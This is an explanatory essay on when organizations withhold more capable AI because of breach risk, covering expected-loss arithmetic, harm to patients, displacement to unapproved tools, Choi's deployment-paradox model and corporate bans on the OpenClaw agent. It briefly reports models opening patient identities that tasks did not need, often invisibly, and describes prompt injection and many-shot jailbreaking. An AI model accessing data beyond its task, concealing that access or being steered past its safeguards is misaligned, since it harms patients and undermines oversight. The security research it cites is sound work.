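# When organizations withhold more capable AI over breach risk, and what that does to safety incentives

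## Withholding, breach exposure and displacement

Organizations sometimes turn down a more capable AI system because a break-in, a theft or an unauthorized action would cost more than the system earns. A hospital, for example, could keep a limited assistant that drafts letters from text a doctor pastes in. Or it could adopt an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out tasks by itself) and let it read every patient record and act in the billing, messaging and prescribing systems. The agent would save far more staff time, but it would also expose far more data and systems to an intruder or a malfunction.

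Hospitals are making this choice now. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a survey of 250 health-sector security and AI officials, conducted for the security company Imprivata, in which 28 percent of organizations had agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting or testing them. An agent with broad access could remove information, change passwords or alter a doctor's orders, and an outsider could take one over by feeding it instructions. Data can also leak without an attacker. In 2024 a meeting assistant from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation, transcribed their discussion of seven patients, and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital.

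Withholding means an organization's choice not to use, release or develop a more capable system that is available to it. A rural clinic that cannot afford such a system is not withholding it, because it is not available to the clinic. Neither is a hospital whose committee has yet to meet, because the hospital has not made a choice.

### Probability times damage

Breach exposure is the expected loss from a system being broken into, stolen, misused or acting without permission. It equals the probability of such an event, p, times the damage if it happens, L.

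To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the assistant and the agent each have a 10 percent chance of a serious breach in a given year. A breach of the assistant costs the hospital $500,000, because the intruder reaches little beyond recent letters. A breach of the agent costs $6 million. Multiplying probability by cost puts the hospital's exposure at $50,000 a year with the assistant and $600,000 with the agent. Unless the agent earns at least $550,000 a year more than the assistant, the hospital is better off keeping the assistant, even though the agent is the better tool.

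In this example, the whole increase comes from damage, which depends on what the hospital lets the agent access and do. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) uses the term "authority exposure" for the data access, links to other systems and rights to act that come with a deployed AI system. Narrow tools that work on restricted data add little authority exposure. In Choi's economic model, a better AI system can lead a firm to deploy AI less, but only where more capability brings more authority exposure. Choi calls this the "deployment paradox".

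In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) gave five language models clinical tasks on synthetic patient records and let the models decide which tools to call. On tasks that did not need patients' identities, three of the models still opened the identifying data in 11 to 38 percent of trials, often without any sign of it in the final answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 never did so, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so only under the two loosest of four access policies. Six of the seven ways of wording the request pressed the model to look, so ordinary use would probably produce lower rates. With one of the three models, under the strictest policy, checking each request before the model could carry it out cut unneeded and invisible access from 3.7 percent to almost nothing. The researchers had specified in the check which kinds of task need identities, which a real hospital would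 have to work out for itself. Still, the check is a fair example of containment, meaning controls that limit how far damage spreads after a breach, such as separated data and narrow permissions. Containment lowers L without making the model less capable.

### The hospital's loss and the patients' loss

The $6 million above is the hospital's own loss from missed revenue, repairs, fines and settlements. Patients are also harmed, and the hospital doesn't pay for most of their losses. External loss is the damage to people outside the organization making the decision. Choi writes it as a multiple, e, of the firm's own loss, so total expected damage is (1 + e) · p · L.

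If e is 1.5, outsiders bear $900,000 of expected loss a year from the agent, on top of the hospital's $600,000. If the hospital expects the agent to earn $700,000 more than the assistant, it comes out $150,000 ahead and adopts the agent, while patients bear the larger loss. An organization that counts only its own losses will therefore withhold less often than if it had to count everyone's.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment, give some idea of how the loss from a breach divides between a hospital and its patients. Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, linked attacks on US hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. Patient volume fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks. In an earlier manuscript of the paper, McGlave,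 Neprash and Nikpay put the first-week fall in Medicare revenue at 19 to 41 percent. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38 percent.

Attacks also affect nearby hospitals, which, according to the manuscript, absorbed most of the patients whom the attacked hospital could not treat. Only around 4 percent of hospitals suffered an attack between 2016 and 2021, but about a quarter of US hospital markets were affected. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies, one of which tracked people who had cardiac arrests outside a hospital. At facilities neighboring the attacked one, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. McGlave and colleagues, however, found no rise in mortality among patients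 admitted to neighboring hospitals. Both results can be right, because cardiac arrest leaves only minutes to act, and a sharp change in a small group can disappear in an average over all admissions. The Medicare data predate hospital AI agents, so they can help show who is harmed when a hospital's systems fail, but not how often an agent would cause such failures.

### Spending on safety

A safety incentive is what an organization gains by spending on containment, safeguards or safer models. The gain may be a smaller expected loss, a better reputation, or the freedom to use a system that was previously too dangerous.

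The hospital that adopted the agent could buy a safeguard that halves the chance of a breach for $400,000 a year. It would decline, because its own expected loss would fall by only $300,000. Patients and other outsiders would gain another $450,000, so the total benefit of $750,000 is well above the price. The hospital has an incentive to invest in safety, but that incentive is too small by the $450,000 that would go to other people.

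The size of the shortfall depends on what the money is spent on. Backups of the billing system protect the hospital's income, while encrypting patients' photographs mostly protects the patients. In one case in the review by Straw and colleagues, attackers on a US health network leaked images of breast cancer patients naked from the waist up. Separating the hospital's networks from one another protects both the hospital and its patients. Some security spending leaves outsiders worse off because it diverts attacks to them, as when burglars skip a house with an alarm and try next door. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, extended a standard model of security spending to cover this effect. They also examined legal cases to gauge how far courts make firms pay for external losses. The more of these losses an organization is liable for, the stronger its incentive to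 invest in safety.

### Who withholds, and what they withhold

The hospital is a firm that buys and uses AI systems. Its exposure is in its own data and operations, and it can limit its use of a system to fewer tasks or fewer records, or not use it at all.

An armed force uses systems too, but it also commissions or builds them. It may lose a battle or its technical lead, because an enemy who captures a device can study it. An AI developer, the company that trains the models, faces theft of the model and misuse by customers, and much of the damage from either would fall on people who never dealt with the company.

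Developers and armed forces can therefore decline to release a system or decline to develop it, which a hospital cannot do. People use "holding back" AI to mean either of these or simply using less of it, but the three leave very different risks. If a hospital uses an agent less, the agent stays on the market for everyone else. If a developer builds a model but does not release it, outside customers cannot misuse it, but a thief can still copy it from the developer's computers and staff can still use it. If the developer never builds the model, there is nothing to steal, though a rival may build something similar.

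A developer that keeps a model off the market may not have slowed down, because it can still use the model itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Such a model can write code, prepare training data and help run experiments for its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff widely used the Mythos Preview model during the later stages of its development, and that the company estimated their productivity rose fourfold on average. Research does not speed up fourfold as a result, since computing power also limits how fast experiments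 can run. But keeping a model in-house frees some computing power that would otherwise serve outside users.

A developer that withholds a model, however, gives up sales, which pay for the next round of training, and whatever it would have learned from outside users. A company short of money might well slow down as a result. For one with ample funds or other products to sell, the gains from using the model internally could outweigh the lost revenue. Stix and colleagues expect some developers to cut back on releases because a model kept internal speeds up its owner's research and gives competitors nothing to learn from. It is therefore hard for outsiders to tell whether a model was withheld over breach risk or for commercial advantage.

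Safety incentives may also be weaker for models used only inside a company. A developer preparing a public release wants to protect its reputation and sell a reliable product, and Stix and colleagues argue that these motives have less force when only staff will use the model. They concede that their comparison of internal and external safeguards is speculative because outsiders see little of internal practice. The law does little to make up for the weaker incentives because, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system externally. Exceptions include California's SB 53, which requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries.

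### When displacement cancels the gain

When an organization withholds a system, people still have the work they wanted it for. Displacement is the movement of the withheld use to another tool, supplier or user. A doctor whose hospital rejects the agent may go back to the old assistant, or may paste the records into a personal chatbot account. The latter is unsanctioned use, meaning staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. If one developer refuses a customer, the customer may buy from another. The danger is greatest when the use moves to a less governed actor, meaning a user or supplier with weaker controls, oversight or legal accountability than the organization that withheld the system.

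A small case from before AI agents shows similar displacement. When South African clinicians lost their hospital communication systems in a cyberattack, some turned to Gmail and social media, in violation of data protection rules, according to a study in the review by Straw and colleagues. The systems were down rather than withheld, but clinicians still needed to talk about patients and used worse channels to do it.

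Whether withholding lowers total risk then depends on how much of the use moves elsewhere and how risky the substitute is. The rule that follows is simple arithmetic, included for illustration and not taken from any of the works above. Let N be the number of uses an organization withholds, and r the risk per use, including losses to outsiders as well as to the organization. Suppose a share s of those uses moves to a substitute whose risk per use is k times r.

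Risk before withholding: N · r

Risk after withholding: s · N · k · r

Withholding lowers total risk only when s · k is less than 1, where s is the share of use that moves to a substitute and k is the substitute's risk per use relative to the withheld system's. If the substitute is three times as risky, withholding helps only if less than a third of the use moves. For example, if the withheld system would have had 1,000 uses with one unit of risk each, total risk falls to 600 units if 200 uses move but rises to 1,500 if 500 move. If the substitute is safer than the withheld system, k is below 1 and total risk falls even if every use moves.

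Use will often spread across several substitutes, and the total is then the sum of each share multiplied by its own k. Suppose half of the agent's intended work goes back to the old assistant at a fifth of the agent's risk, 30 percent goes to personal chatbot accounts at three times the risk, and the rest does not get done. The sum is 0.1 plus 0.9, or 1, so the hospital has given up the agent without changing total risk.

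k is hard to estimate. It combines the likelihood of a breach with the damage done, so an account that is six times as likely to leak but does half the damage has a k of 3. Damage from personal accounts may not be small, even if a doctor pastes in one record at a time whereas an agent reads them all. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports a case in which a single worker exposed thousands of people. The share s is no easier to estimate. *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) reports an Imprivata survey in which almost three in four organizations "at least sometimes" put AI tools or agents into use without formal approval from their IT department. "At least sometimes" covers one lapse as well as a settled habit, and Imprivata is a security vendor with an interest in the answer. Not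 all such use is displacement, because people also use unapproved tools for convenience, sometimes even when an approved one is available.

A developer that refuses a customer eliminates its own exposure from that customer, whatever the customer then does with a rival's model. The rival and the public bear the extra risk. Withholding can therefore be sensible for the developer even when it raises total risk, and the developer may never notice the increase.

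The rule so far treats use as moving to a substitute at once, but the move often takes months. Delay has value even when all of the use eventually moves, provided that defenses improve in the meantime. Suppose people would use the agent 1,000 times a month for a year, at one unit of risk per use. Withholding stops this use for six months, after which all of it moves to a substitute three times as risky. If defenses don't improve, the year's risk is 12,000 units without withholding and 18,000 with it. If better defenses cut the risk of every tool by three-quarters at the six-month mark, the year's risk is 7,500 units without withholding and 4,500 with it. In this example, withholding lowers the year's risk only if better defenses cut risk by more than half.

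Delay is harder to justify over a longer period because it avoids risk for only six months, while the riskier substitute stays in use. Over two years instead of one, defenses would have to cut the risk by more than five-sixths for the same delay to be worthwhile.

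## Why a firm may deploy a more capable system less

The hospital in the earlier example chose between two systems, each with a fixed chance of a breach and a fixed cost if one happened. A real firm can also decide how widely to use a system, such as in two hospital departments instead of twenty, and how much to spend on protecting it. In the model that Choi published in April 2026, the firm makes both decisions at once. Even when it buys all the protection that is worth its price, a firm that acquires a better AI system sometimes ends up using AI less than before.

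The model is based on one in Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which considers a firm protecting a set of information, such as a customer list. The firm takes as given how likely an attack is, how likely it is to succeed without further security spending, and how much a success would cost. It chooses only how much to spend on reducing the chance of success, and it should stop when another dollar of security saves less than a dollar of expected loss. In one numerical case, a firm with an expected loss of $400,000 does best to spend $100,000, which halves the chance of a breach. For two broad families of formulas linking spending to breach probability, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. Their model excludes catastrophic losses and doesn't let the firm reduce how much it has to protect.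 A firm deploying AI can do so by limiting how much of its work and data the AI can reach.

### The firm's profit

In Choi's model, a firm chooses α, how widely it deploys AI, and d, how much it spends on securing that AI. It takes three other quantities as given. Capability, θ, measures how good the AI system is. Organizational readiness, μ, includes redesigned workflows and well-kept data, which make AI more useful without giving it more authority. Breach-loss magnitude, λ, is high when a break-in spreads easily from one system to the next or when the law makes the firm pay heavily for it. Better containment lowers λ, but Choi assumes this takes years. All five are index numbers, so a deployment of 1.5 means only that the firm uses AI more widely than at 1.0.

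The firm's profit from AI is:

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] · λαθ − d

The first term is the productivity gain. The second is the friction of spreading AI through an organization, which grows faster than deployment does. With only these two terms, the firm would deploy θ + μ.

The third term is breach exposure. The probability of a breach, α/(α + d), rises with deployment because every agent, connection and automated workflow gives attackers another way in, and it falls as the firm spends on security. This probability covers only the extra exposure that AI creates, so a value of 1 when d is zero means that the extra exposure is undefended, not that a breach of the whole firm is certain. The damage, λαθ, includes θ because Choi assumes that a more capable system comes with proportionally more authority exposure. Capability therefore raises both the gain and the loss. The last term is security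 spending.

### Choosing how much to spend on security

For any level of deployment, the firm should raise d until the last unit of spending prevents exactly one unit of expected loss. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to d to zero gives λα²θ/(α + d)² = 1, and therefore:

d = α(√(λθ) − 1), if λθ is more than 1

If λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of spending would prevent no more than one unit of loss, so the firm spends nothing. Above that point, substituting the best d into the breach probability gives:

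p = 1/√(λθ)

This expression does not depend on deployment. A firm that doubles its deployment also doubles its security spending, so the chance of a breach stays the same. Greater capability lowers that chance, because the firm has more to lose and guards more heavily against a breach. The paradox therefore comes from the damage each breach does and the cost of preventing it, not from more capable systems being breached more often.

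Choi's formula for breach probability belongs to one of Gordon and Loeb's two families. For Choi's version, their result limits the firm's security spending to 25 percent of the loss it would expect with no protection, however capable the system is.

### Choosing how widely to deploy

Each unit of deployment now costs the firm √(λθ) in expected breach losses and √(λθ) − 1 in security spending, or 2√(λθ) − 1 in total. If the firm spends nothing on security, the cost per unit is simply λθ. Subtracting these costs from the productivity gain and maximizing profit gives the best level of deployment, α*:

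α* = μ + θ(1 − λ), if λθ is 1 or less

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), if λθ is more than 1

The two formulas give the same value at λθ = 1, the boundary between them. The firm's profit at the best level of deployment, α*, is α*²/2, so the AI's value to the firm rises and falls with that level.

When capability θ rises by a small amount, each unit of deployment becomes more productive by the same amount. If the firm spends nothing on security, the expected loss per unit rises by λ times that amount, which exceeds the gain when λ is more than 1. If the firm does spend on security, the cost per unit rises by √(λ/θ) times that amount, which exceeds the gain while θ is less than λ. A firm with λ above 1 therefore deploys AI less as capability rises toward λ. Its deployment reaches a minimum of μ + 1 − λ when θ equals λ, then increases. A firm with λ of 1 or less never reduces deployment as capability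 rises.

With λ at 2, for example, an improvement from θ = 1 to θ = 2 raises the security cost of each unit of deployment from 1.83 to 3.00, an increase of 1.17, while productivity rises by only 1. An improvement from 4 to 5 adds the same productivity but only 0.67 to the cost. The increases shrink because the firm protects its AI more as the danger grows. If it could not protect its AI at all, each one-unit increase in θ would add 2 to the cost, and deployment would never recover.

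Earlier work on regulation found a similar reversal. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds that if the damage from a technology is large and proportional to its productivity, faster productivity growth makes slower adoption best for society. In that model, society has a reason to wait because it can learn about the risks over time. Choi's firm cuts back even though it has nothing to learn and is pursuing its own profit.

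### Healthcare: the firm that keeps its old system

Choi's most exposed industry is healthcare, with λ and μ both set to 2. The firm can replace its old system, which has a capability of 0.5, with one that has a capability of 2. The table uses Choi's formulas to show results for this firm across a wider range of capability.

| Capability θ | Deployment | Breach probability | Expected breach loss | Security spending | Value to the firm |
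|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 2.70 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 4.5 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 4.50 | 3.00 | 1.13 |

Before breach losses and security spending, the firm would make 3.5 from the new, more capable system and about 2.6 from the old one. Those costs would be 3.0 with the new system but only 1.5 with the old one. The firm is left with 0.50 if it upgrades and 1.13 if it doesn't, so it keeps the old system. Choi calls this the "sandboxing trap".

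Deployment of the new system starts to rise again once θ passes 2, but the firm still should not upgrade at that point. When λ times the old system's capability is at least 1, as it just is here, an upgrade pays only if:

√θ (new) + √θ (old) > 2√λ

If the old system's capability is 0.5 and λ is 2, a new system is worth more to the firm than the old one only if its capability exceeds 4.5. Between 2 and 4.5, each new release is worth more than the one before it but less than the system the firm already has.

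Greater organizational readiness (a higher μ) raises deployment by the same amount with either system, so it cannot get the firm out of the trap. A hospital with better workflows and cleaner data would use its AI more but still refuse the upgrade.

A firm can also deploy a more capable system less and still be more exposed to breaches. If the hospital upgraded to θ = 2 and cut deployment by a third, its expected breach loss would rise by a third, from 1.5 to 2.0. The loss stays at 1.5 only if the hospital refuses the upgrade. An upgrade breaks even at 4.5, where expected breach losses are three times as high. Higher productivity compensates the hospital for that increase, but it does not compensate any patients who share in the losses.

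### Retail, industrial and financial firms

Choi sets λ for each industry by dividing its average breach cost in IBM's 2024 survey by the global average of $4.88 million. In every calculation, μ is 2 and firms can upgrade from a capability of 0.5 to 2.

| Industry | Average breach cost | λ | Deployment, old system | Deployment, new system | Value, old system | Value, new system | Upgrades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
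| Retail | $3.48 million | 0.71 | 2.15 | 2.62 | 2.30 | 3.42 | Yes |
| Industrial | $5.56 million | 1.14 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Financial | $6.08 million | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.76 | 1.69 | No |
| Healthcare | $9.77 million | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.50 | No |

If breaches cost nothing, all four firms would deploy the new system at a level of 4. The retailer deploys about a third less than that, and the hospital three-quarters less. The retailer, with λ below 1, deploys more AI with every improvement in capability. The industrial firm's deployment dips to 1.87 at a capability of 1, but the dip is shallow and is over by the time capability reaches 2.

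The financial firm comes close to upgrading. Its turning point is at 1.25, so at a capability of 2 its deployment is rising again but is still slightly below the level of the old system. By Choi's formula, the firm would upgrade at a capability of about 2.2. The two options differ in value by about 4 percent, so the firm's choice does not reflect a strong aversion to AI, though a reader who saw only that it had turned down a better system could easily think so.

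### If authority does not grow with capability

The paradox depends most on the assumption that a more capable system gets more authority exposure. As a robustness check, Choi lets authority grow with capability raised to a power γ, where γ = 1 is the original model. The paradox shrinks quickly as γ falls below 1, and it disappears at γ = 0, where authority does not grow with capability. With λ at 2 and γ at one half, deployment falls only until capability reaches about 0.63, compared with 2 when γ is 1.

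The hospital's upgrade is just as sensitive to how much authority the new system gets. If it gets the same authority as the old one, Choi's formula puts deployment at 3.0, twice the old level, and value to the firm at 4.5, four times the old level. The upgrade remains worthwhile until authority reaches about 3.1 times the old level, so a hospital that raised authority somewhat less than the fourfold rise in capability would avoid the trap.

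These figures overstate the benefit of containment because the model assumes that an agent with narrow access is as productive as one with wide access. An agent that can't open the billing system won't save anyone time on billing. Firms often have to give up some of an agent's usefulness to limit what it exposes, so the trap is harder to escape than the formula implies.

*Separating Capability from Permission*, a 2026 governance framework, defines five levels of autonomy by what an organization authorizes an agent to do, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do. At the lowest level, an agent carries out bounded tasks when a person calls on it. At the third, it works through several steps while people supervise it and can interrupt it and undo what it did. At the highest, it acts on its own within approved limits. A firm could therefore run a very capable model at the lowest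 level, though the framework is not evidence that firms do so.

Some evidence suggests that how much organizations let AI do depends more on what is at stake in the task than on how good the model is. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several safety-critical organizations limited AI to completing code inside components that people had defined, while another organization let agents draft requirements, write and test code, and analyze legal documents. One organization used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer its old software but left major architectural decisions to people.

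Authority can also grow when capability doesn't. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that in the longest sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the time it worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Experienced users also approved its actions automatically more often. Working time is only a rough measure of authority, but the finding suggests a limitation of Choi's model, in which the hospital holds its exposure steady by keeping the old system. If staff gradually let that system do more, exposure will rise without any upgrade.

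The weak controls that Choi assumes seem common among firms that have had an AI-related breach. Claims Journal (2026) reports IBM's finding that 92 percent of organizations with such a breach lacked proper controls on access to AI. Without the same figure for organizations that had no such breach, it is hard to know whether weak controls caused the breaches or were simply the norm. For the paradox to hold, weak controls need only be the norm in high-loss industries.

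### Attackers who respond

In Choi's model, the chance of a breach depends on what the firm deploys and what it spends, and no attacker decides whether to strike. Choi expects that adding an attacker who responds to the firm's choices would widen the paradox, because a more capable system is a more attractive target.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) gives some support to this. In its model, the attacker and the defender both invest in AI. The attacker's investment strengthens attacks and also weakens the defender's protection, and this weakening is greater when more protection is in place. The model reduces to Gordon and Loeb's if the attacker does not respond, but the defender's optimal spending rises if the attacker does. That would make each unit of deployment more expensive for Choi's hospital to protect, and the new system an even worse buy.

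Greater capability may also give attackers new ways to breach a system. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives the example of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a model's long context window (the text it can take in at once) with demonstrations that steer it past its safeguards. Models with short windows leave less room for this. In Choi's main model, capability makes breaches worse but opens no new routes for them. A robustness check partly addresses this by letting the number of entry points grow faster than deployment. Security spending can then no longer hold the breach probability steady, and the paradox can become stronger.

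The same work by Majumdar and Chavan also gives the best reason to think that an active attacker might weaken the paradox. In their model, the defender commits to its security first, and the attacker then decides how hard to look for a way in. With enough security in place, the search isn't worth the effort and the attacker doesn't attack. Choi's formula has no such threshold, since each extra unit of spending only makes a breach a little less likely. A firm that could afford to deter attackers altogether might deploy a capable system widely. But deterrence can cost more than the firm would gain from it, and it costs most when a breach would be worth most to the attacker. This is a problem for hospitals, because attackers continue to target patients' personal information for identity theft and fraud, according to IBM's 2026 breach report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average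 Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million*.

Deterrence also doesn't prevent an agent from acting without permission or staff from misconfiguring it. On balance, by assuming a passive attacker, Choi probably understates the paradox in healthcare and could overstate it in industries where attackers have less to gain.

### AI that helps the defender

Choi's model also leaves out the possibility that better AI improves security, for instance by spotting intruders or enforcing access rules. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) put the average cost of a breach $1.93 million lower at organizations that used AI and automation extensively in their security than at organizations that used none. Organizations with advanced security tools are probably better prepared in other ways too, so AI may account for only part of the difference. Attackers also benefit from AI. IBM (2026) classed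 one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, up 56 percent from the year before, with an average cost of $6 million.

How much this matters to the upgrade depends on whether the better security comes with the new system. If replacing the old system lowered the hospital's λ from 2 to just above 1.5, the upgrade would break even. If the hospital can buy the security tools separately, they protect the old system too, which makes keeping it more attractive. By Choi's formulas, λ would then have to fall to about 1.2 before the hospital upgraded. A hospital could run most of the tools IBM has in mind, such as those for sorting alerts or scanning for vulnerabilities, without giving an agent access to its prescribing system.

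### Rivals and lower-risk uses

The firm in the model has no competitors, so its old system is worth 1.13 whatever anyone else does. If a rival hospital group with better containment adopts the new system and offers faster or cheaper care, keeping the old system becomes less valuable. Upgrading lowers the value of Choi's hospital by about 0.63, so it would upgrade once holding back lost it more than that in business. Choi acknowledges that competition could push firms into adopting systems that lower their value, and leave a whole industry more exposed and less profitable. The refusal to upgrade is therefore most plausible where customers can't easily leave, as with the only hospital in a district. It is least plausible in a business like online retail, where by Choi's figures a firm would upgrade even without competitors.

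Another simplification is that deployment is a single number. Firms use AI for many tasks, some of which require little authority. Choi sketches a version with high-authority and low-authority uses. In that version, a firm with weak controls shifts toward low-authority uses as capability rises, even while its total deployment falls. For example, a hospital might stop using the agent for prescribing and have it summarize published research instead. A survey that counted only how many staff use AI could miss this withholding.

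### Breach costs as a measure of λ

Choi does not estimate λ from data on AI. The figures in the industry table come from average breach costs, and Choi uses them to rank industries, treating the numbers themselves as illustrative. The ranking is reasonable, but the numbers vary a good deal.

Healthcare's average breach cost fell from $9.77 million in the 2024 survey to $6.64 million in IBM's *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), where the global average is $4.99 million. Choi's method would now give healthcare a λ of 1.33 instead of 2.00. Infosecurity Magazine gives 2026 averages of $6.3 million for finance and $5.5 million for industry, for λ values of 1.26 and 1.10. The three firms still make the same decisions about an upgrade to a capability of 2, but the hospital is no longer an outlier. It would adopt a new system at a capability of about 2.4, compared with 4.5 on the 2024 figures.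 Nothing in the model explains such a large change in two years.

A more basic problem is that Choi sets λ to 1 at the global average breach cost, and 1 is also the value above which the paradox can occur in the model. Because of this scaling, only industries with above-average breach costs can show the paradox. Had Choi set λ to 1 at twice the global average, healthcare would have come out at 1.00 and no industry in the table would have shown the paradox. Choi acknowledges that the thresholds depend on the scaling and says the main result is that a range exists in which security costs outgrow productivity. The mathematics does establish that such a range exists, but breach costs can't establish whether any actual hospital is in it.

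They also measure something different from λ, which in the model is the damage for a given amount of deployment and authority. IBM's average covers breaches of every kind, and in healthcare 41 percent of them began with an IT failure or human error. An industry's average could be high because its networks are poorly separated, which λ is meant to reflect, but also because its records are unusually valuable or because notifying patients and paying fines is expensive. Estimating λ for an AI agent would require knowing what an intruder could reach through the agent, and no public dataset records that.

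### What would refute the model

Choi predicts that in high-loss industries, firms whose controls do not keep authority separate from capability will deploy AI less as it improves, or at least level off, whereas most accounts of technology adoption predict that firms will use it more. Firms with strong controls in the same industries should show less of this effect, and some firms with weak controls should keep old systems or confine new ones to isolated uses. Choi states that the paradox does not describe high-loss firms with weak controls if they steadily increase deployment as capability improves, with no dip or plateau in the range where one should occur.

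A test would compare how deployment changes with capability across firms that differ in their likely breach losses and in the quality of their controls. Both comparisons are necessary because regulation, tight budgets or long purchasing cycles could each slow AI adoption at hospitals and produce a plateau in deployment unrelated to breaches. If breach exposure is the cause, the plateau should be much weaker at hospitals that audit permissions and separate their networks well.

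Current adoption figures can't settle whether firms hold back more capable systems. The Imprivata survey found agents already in production at many health organizations. This doesn't rule out the prediction that the industry will hold back, because the prediction is about change and the survey measured adoption at only one point in time. The survey also didn't cover how much authority those agents had.

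In the model, deployment falls with capability up to θ = λ and rises after it, but nobody has a scale for measuring θ for a real AI system or λ for a real firm. A researcher who finds deployment rising at hospitals with weak controls could therefore always defend the model by concluding that AI has already passed those hospitals' turning point. To prevent this, the researcher would have to state which systems and firms fall on each side of the turning point before looking at the deployment data.

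## How firms restrict AI and what their staff do instead

In Choi's model, a firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on securing it. In practice, a firm worried about a breach also has to choose how to restrict it. The firm can ban a tool, keep staff on an older or weaker model, try the new one on a separate machine with no real data, limit what the system can open and change, or require a person to approve its actions.

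These restrictions protect against different things. A ban, if staff obey it, takes away all the authority the tool would have had. An isolated trial does nearly the same while letting the firm learn how the tool behaves. Narrow permissions limit the damage from a breach but do little to make one less likely. An approval step catches some of an agent's mistakes, but it is weak protection against an intruder who has stolen the agent's password and can log in directly.

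Restrictions also differ in how visible they are. Firms usually announce a ban in a memo to all staff, which journalists can obtain. They have nothing to announce when they keep last year's model or use a new system in fewer departments than they could. The latter is closer to the cutback that Choi's model predicts. Such choices are hard to document, so most known cases are bans.

### Bans on chatbots and agents

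In spring 2023, engineers at Samsung Electronics pasted internal source code into ChatGPT. In May the company sent staff a memo barring generative AI tools on its devices and internal networks. It worried that text entered into these tools would stay on outside servers, where Samsung could not retrieve or delete it and other users might see it. Samsung also asked staff who used such tools on their own devices not to enter company information, so it evidently expected some use to continue there. It called the ban temporary, and in November 2023 it announced Gauss, its own model, which staff were already using.

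A chatbot of that kind could leak only what the engineers typed into it, but an agent can fetch information by itself. In early 2026 several firms banned a free, open-source agent called OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who in January told the 20 employees of his startup to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. A Meta executive told his team that they could lose their jobs for running it on their regular work laptops. The OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, reports that the South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it.

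CloudOne Digital barred OpenClaw from every device and environment the company manages. Its *Company-Wide Security Alert* explains that typical chatbots answer questions, while OpenClaw can connect to a user's email and chat, read and write files, run commands and install extensions. The company considered this an unacceptable risk.

These objections concern the agent's authority to act with an employee's full access. A firm that bans OpenClaw may not be giving up a better model, because OpenClaw works with language models that staff can also reach through an ordinary chat window. The objections fit Choi's account of why firms hold back, but they don't confirm the deployment paradox, in which deployment falls as capability rises, because a firm could ban OpenClaw and adopt other agents in the same month.

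OpenClaw also had ordinary software flaws. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists an authentication bypass, which lets an intruder skip the login, and log poisoning, which lets an intruder plant malicious text in the agent's records. Firms ban badly secured software whether or not it contains AI, so some of these bans might have ended once someone fixed the flaws. The same entry says Meta banned the tool, but the Wired report describes one executive's instruction to his own team, which is weaker evidence of a company policy.

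### Approval steps and their limits

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and blocked checkout, account access and pricing for millions of customers, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. The Decoder, citing an internal email obtained by the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change.

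Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no new approval requirements, that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that AI had written none of the code at fault. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for the meeting about the outages, and the earlier one named AI-assisted changes as a factor. Because both the cause and the response are disputed, the case is poor evidence that a large company restricted AI after a failure, though people often cite it as such.

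Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an agent drew inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki and an engineer followed it. *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar incident at Meta, where an employee acted on an agent's advice and gave other employees access to sensitive company and customer information. Meta says it has no evidence that anyone looked at it. In both cases, a person between the AI and the system failed to stop the mistake. An approval step helps only if the person approving can tell good advice from bad and has time to check.

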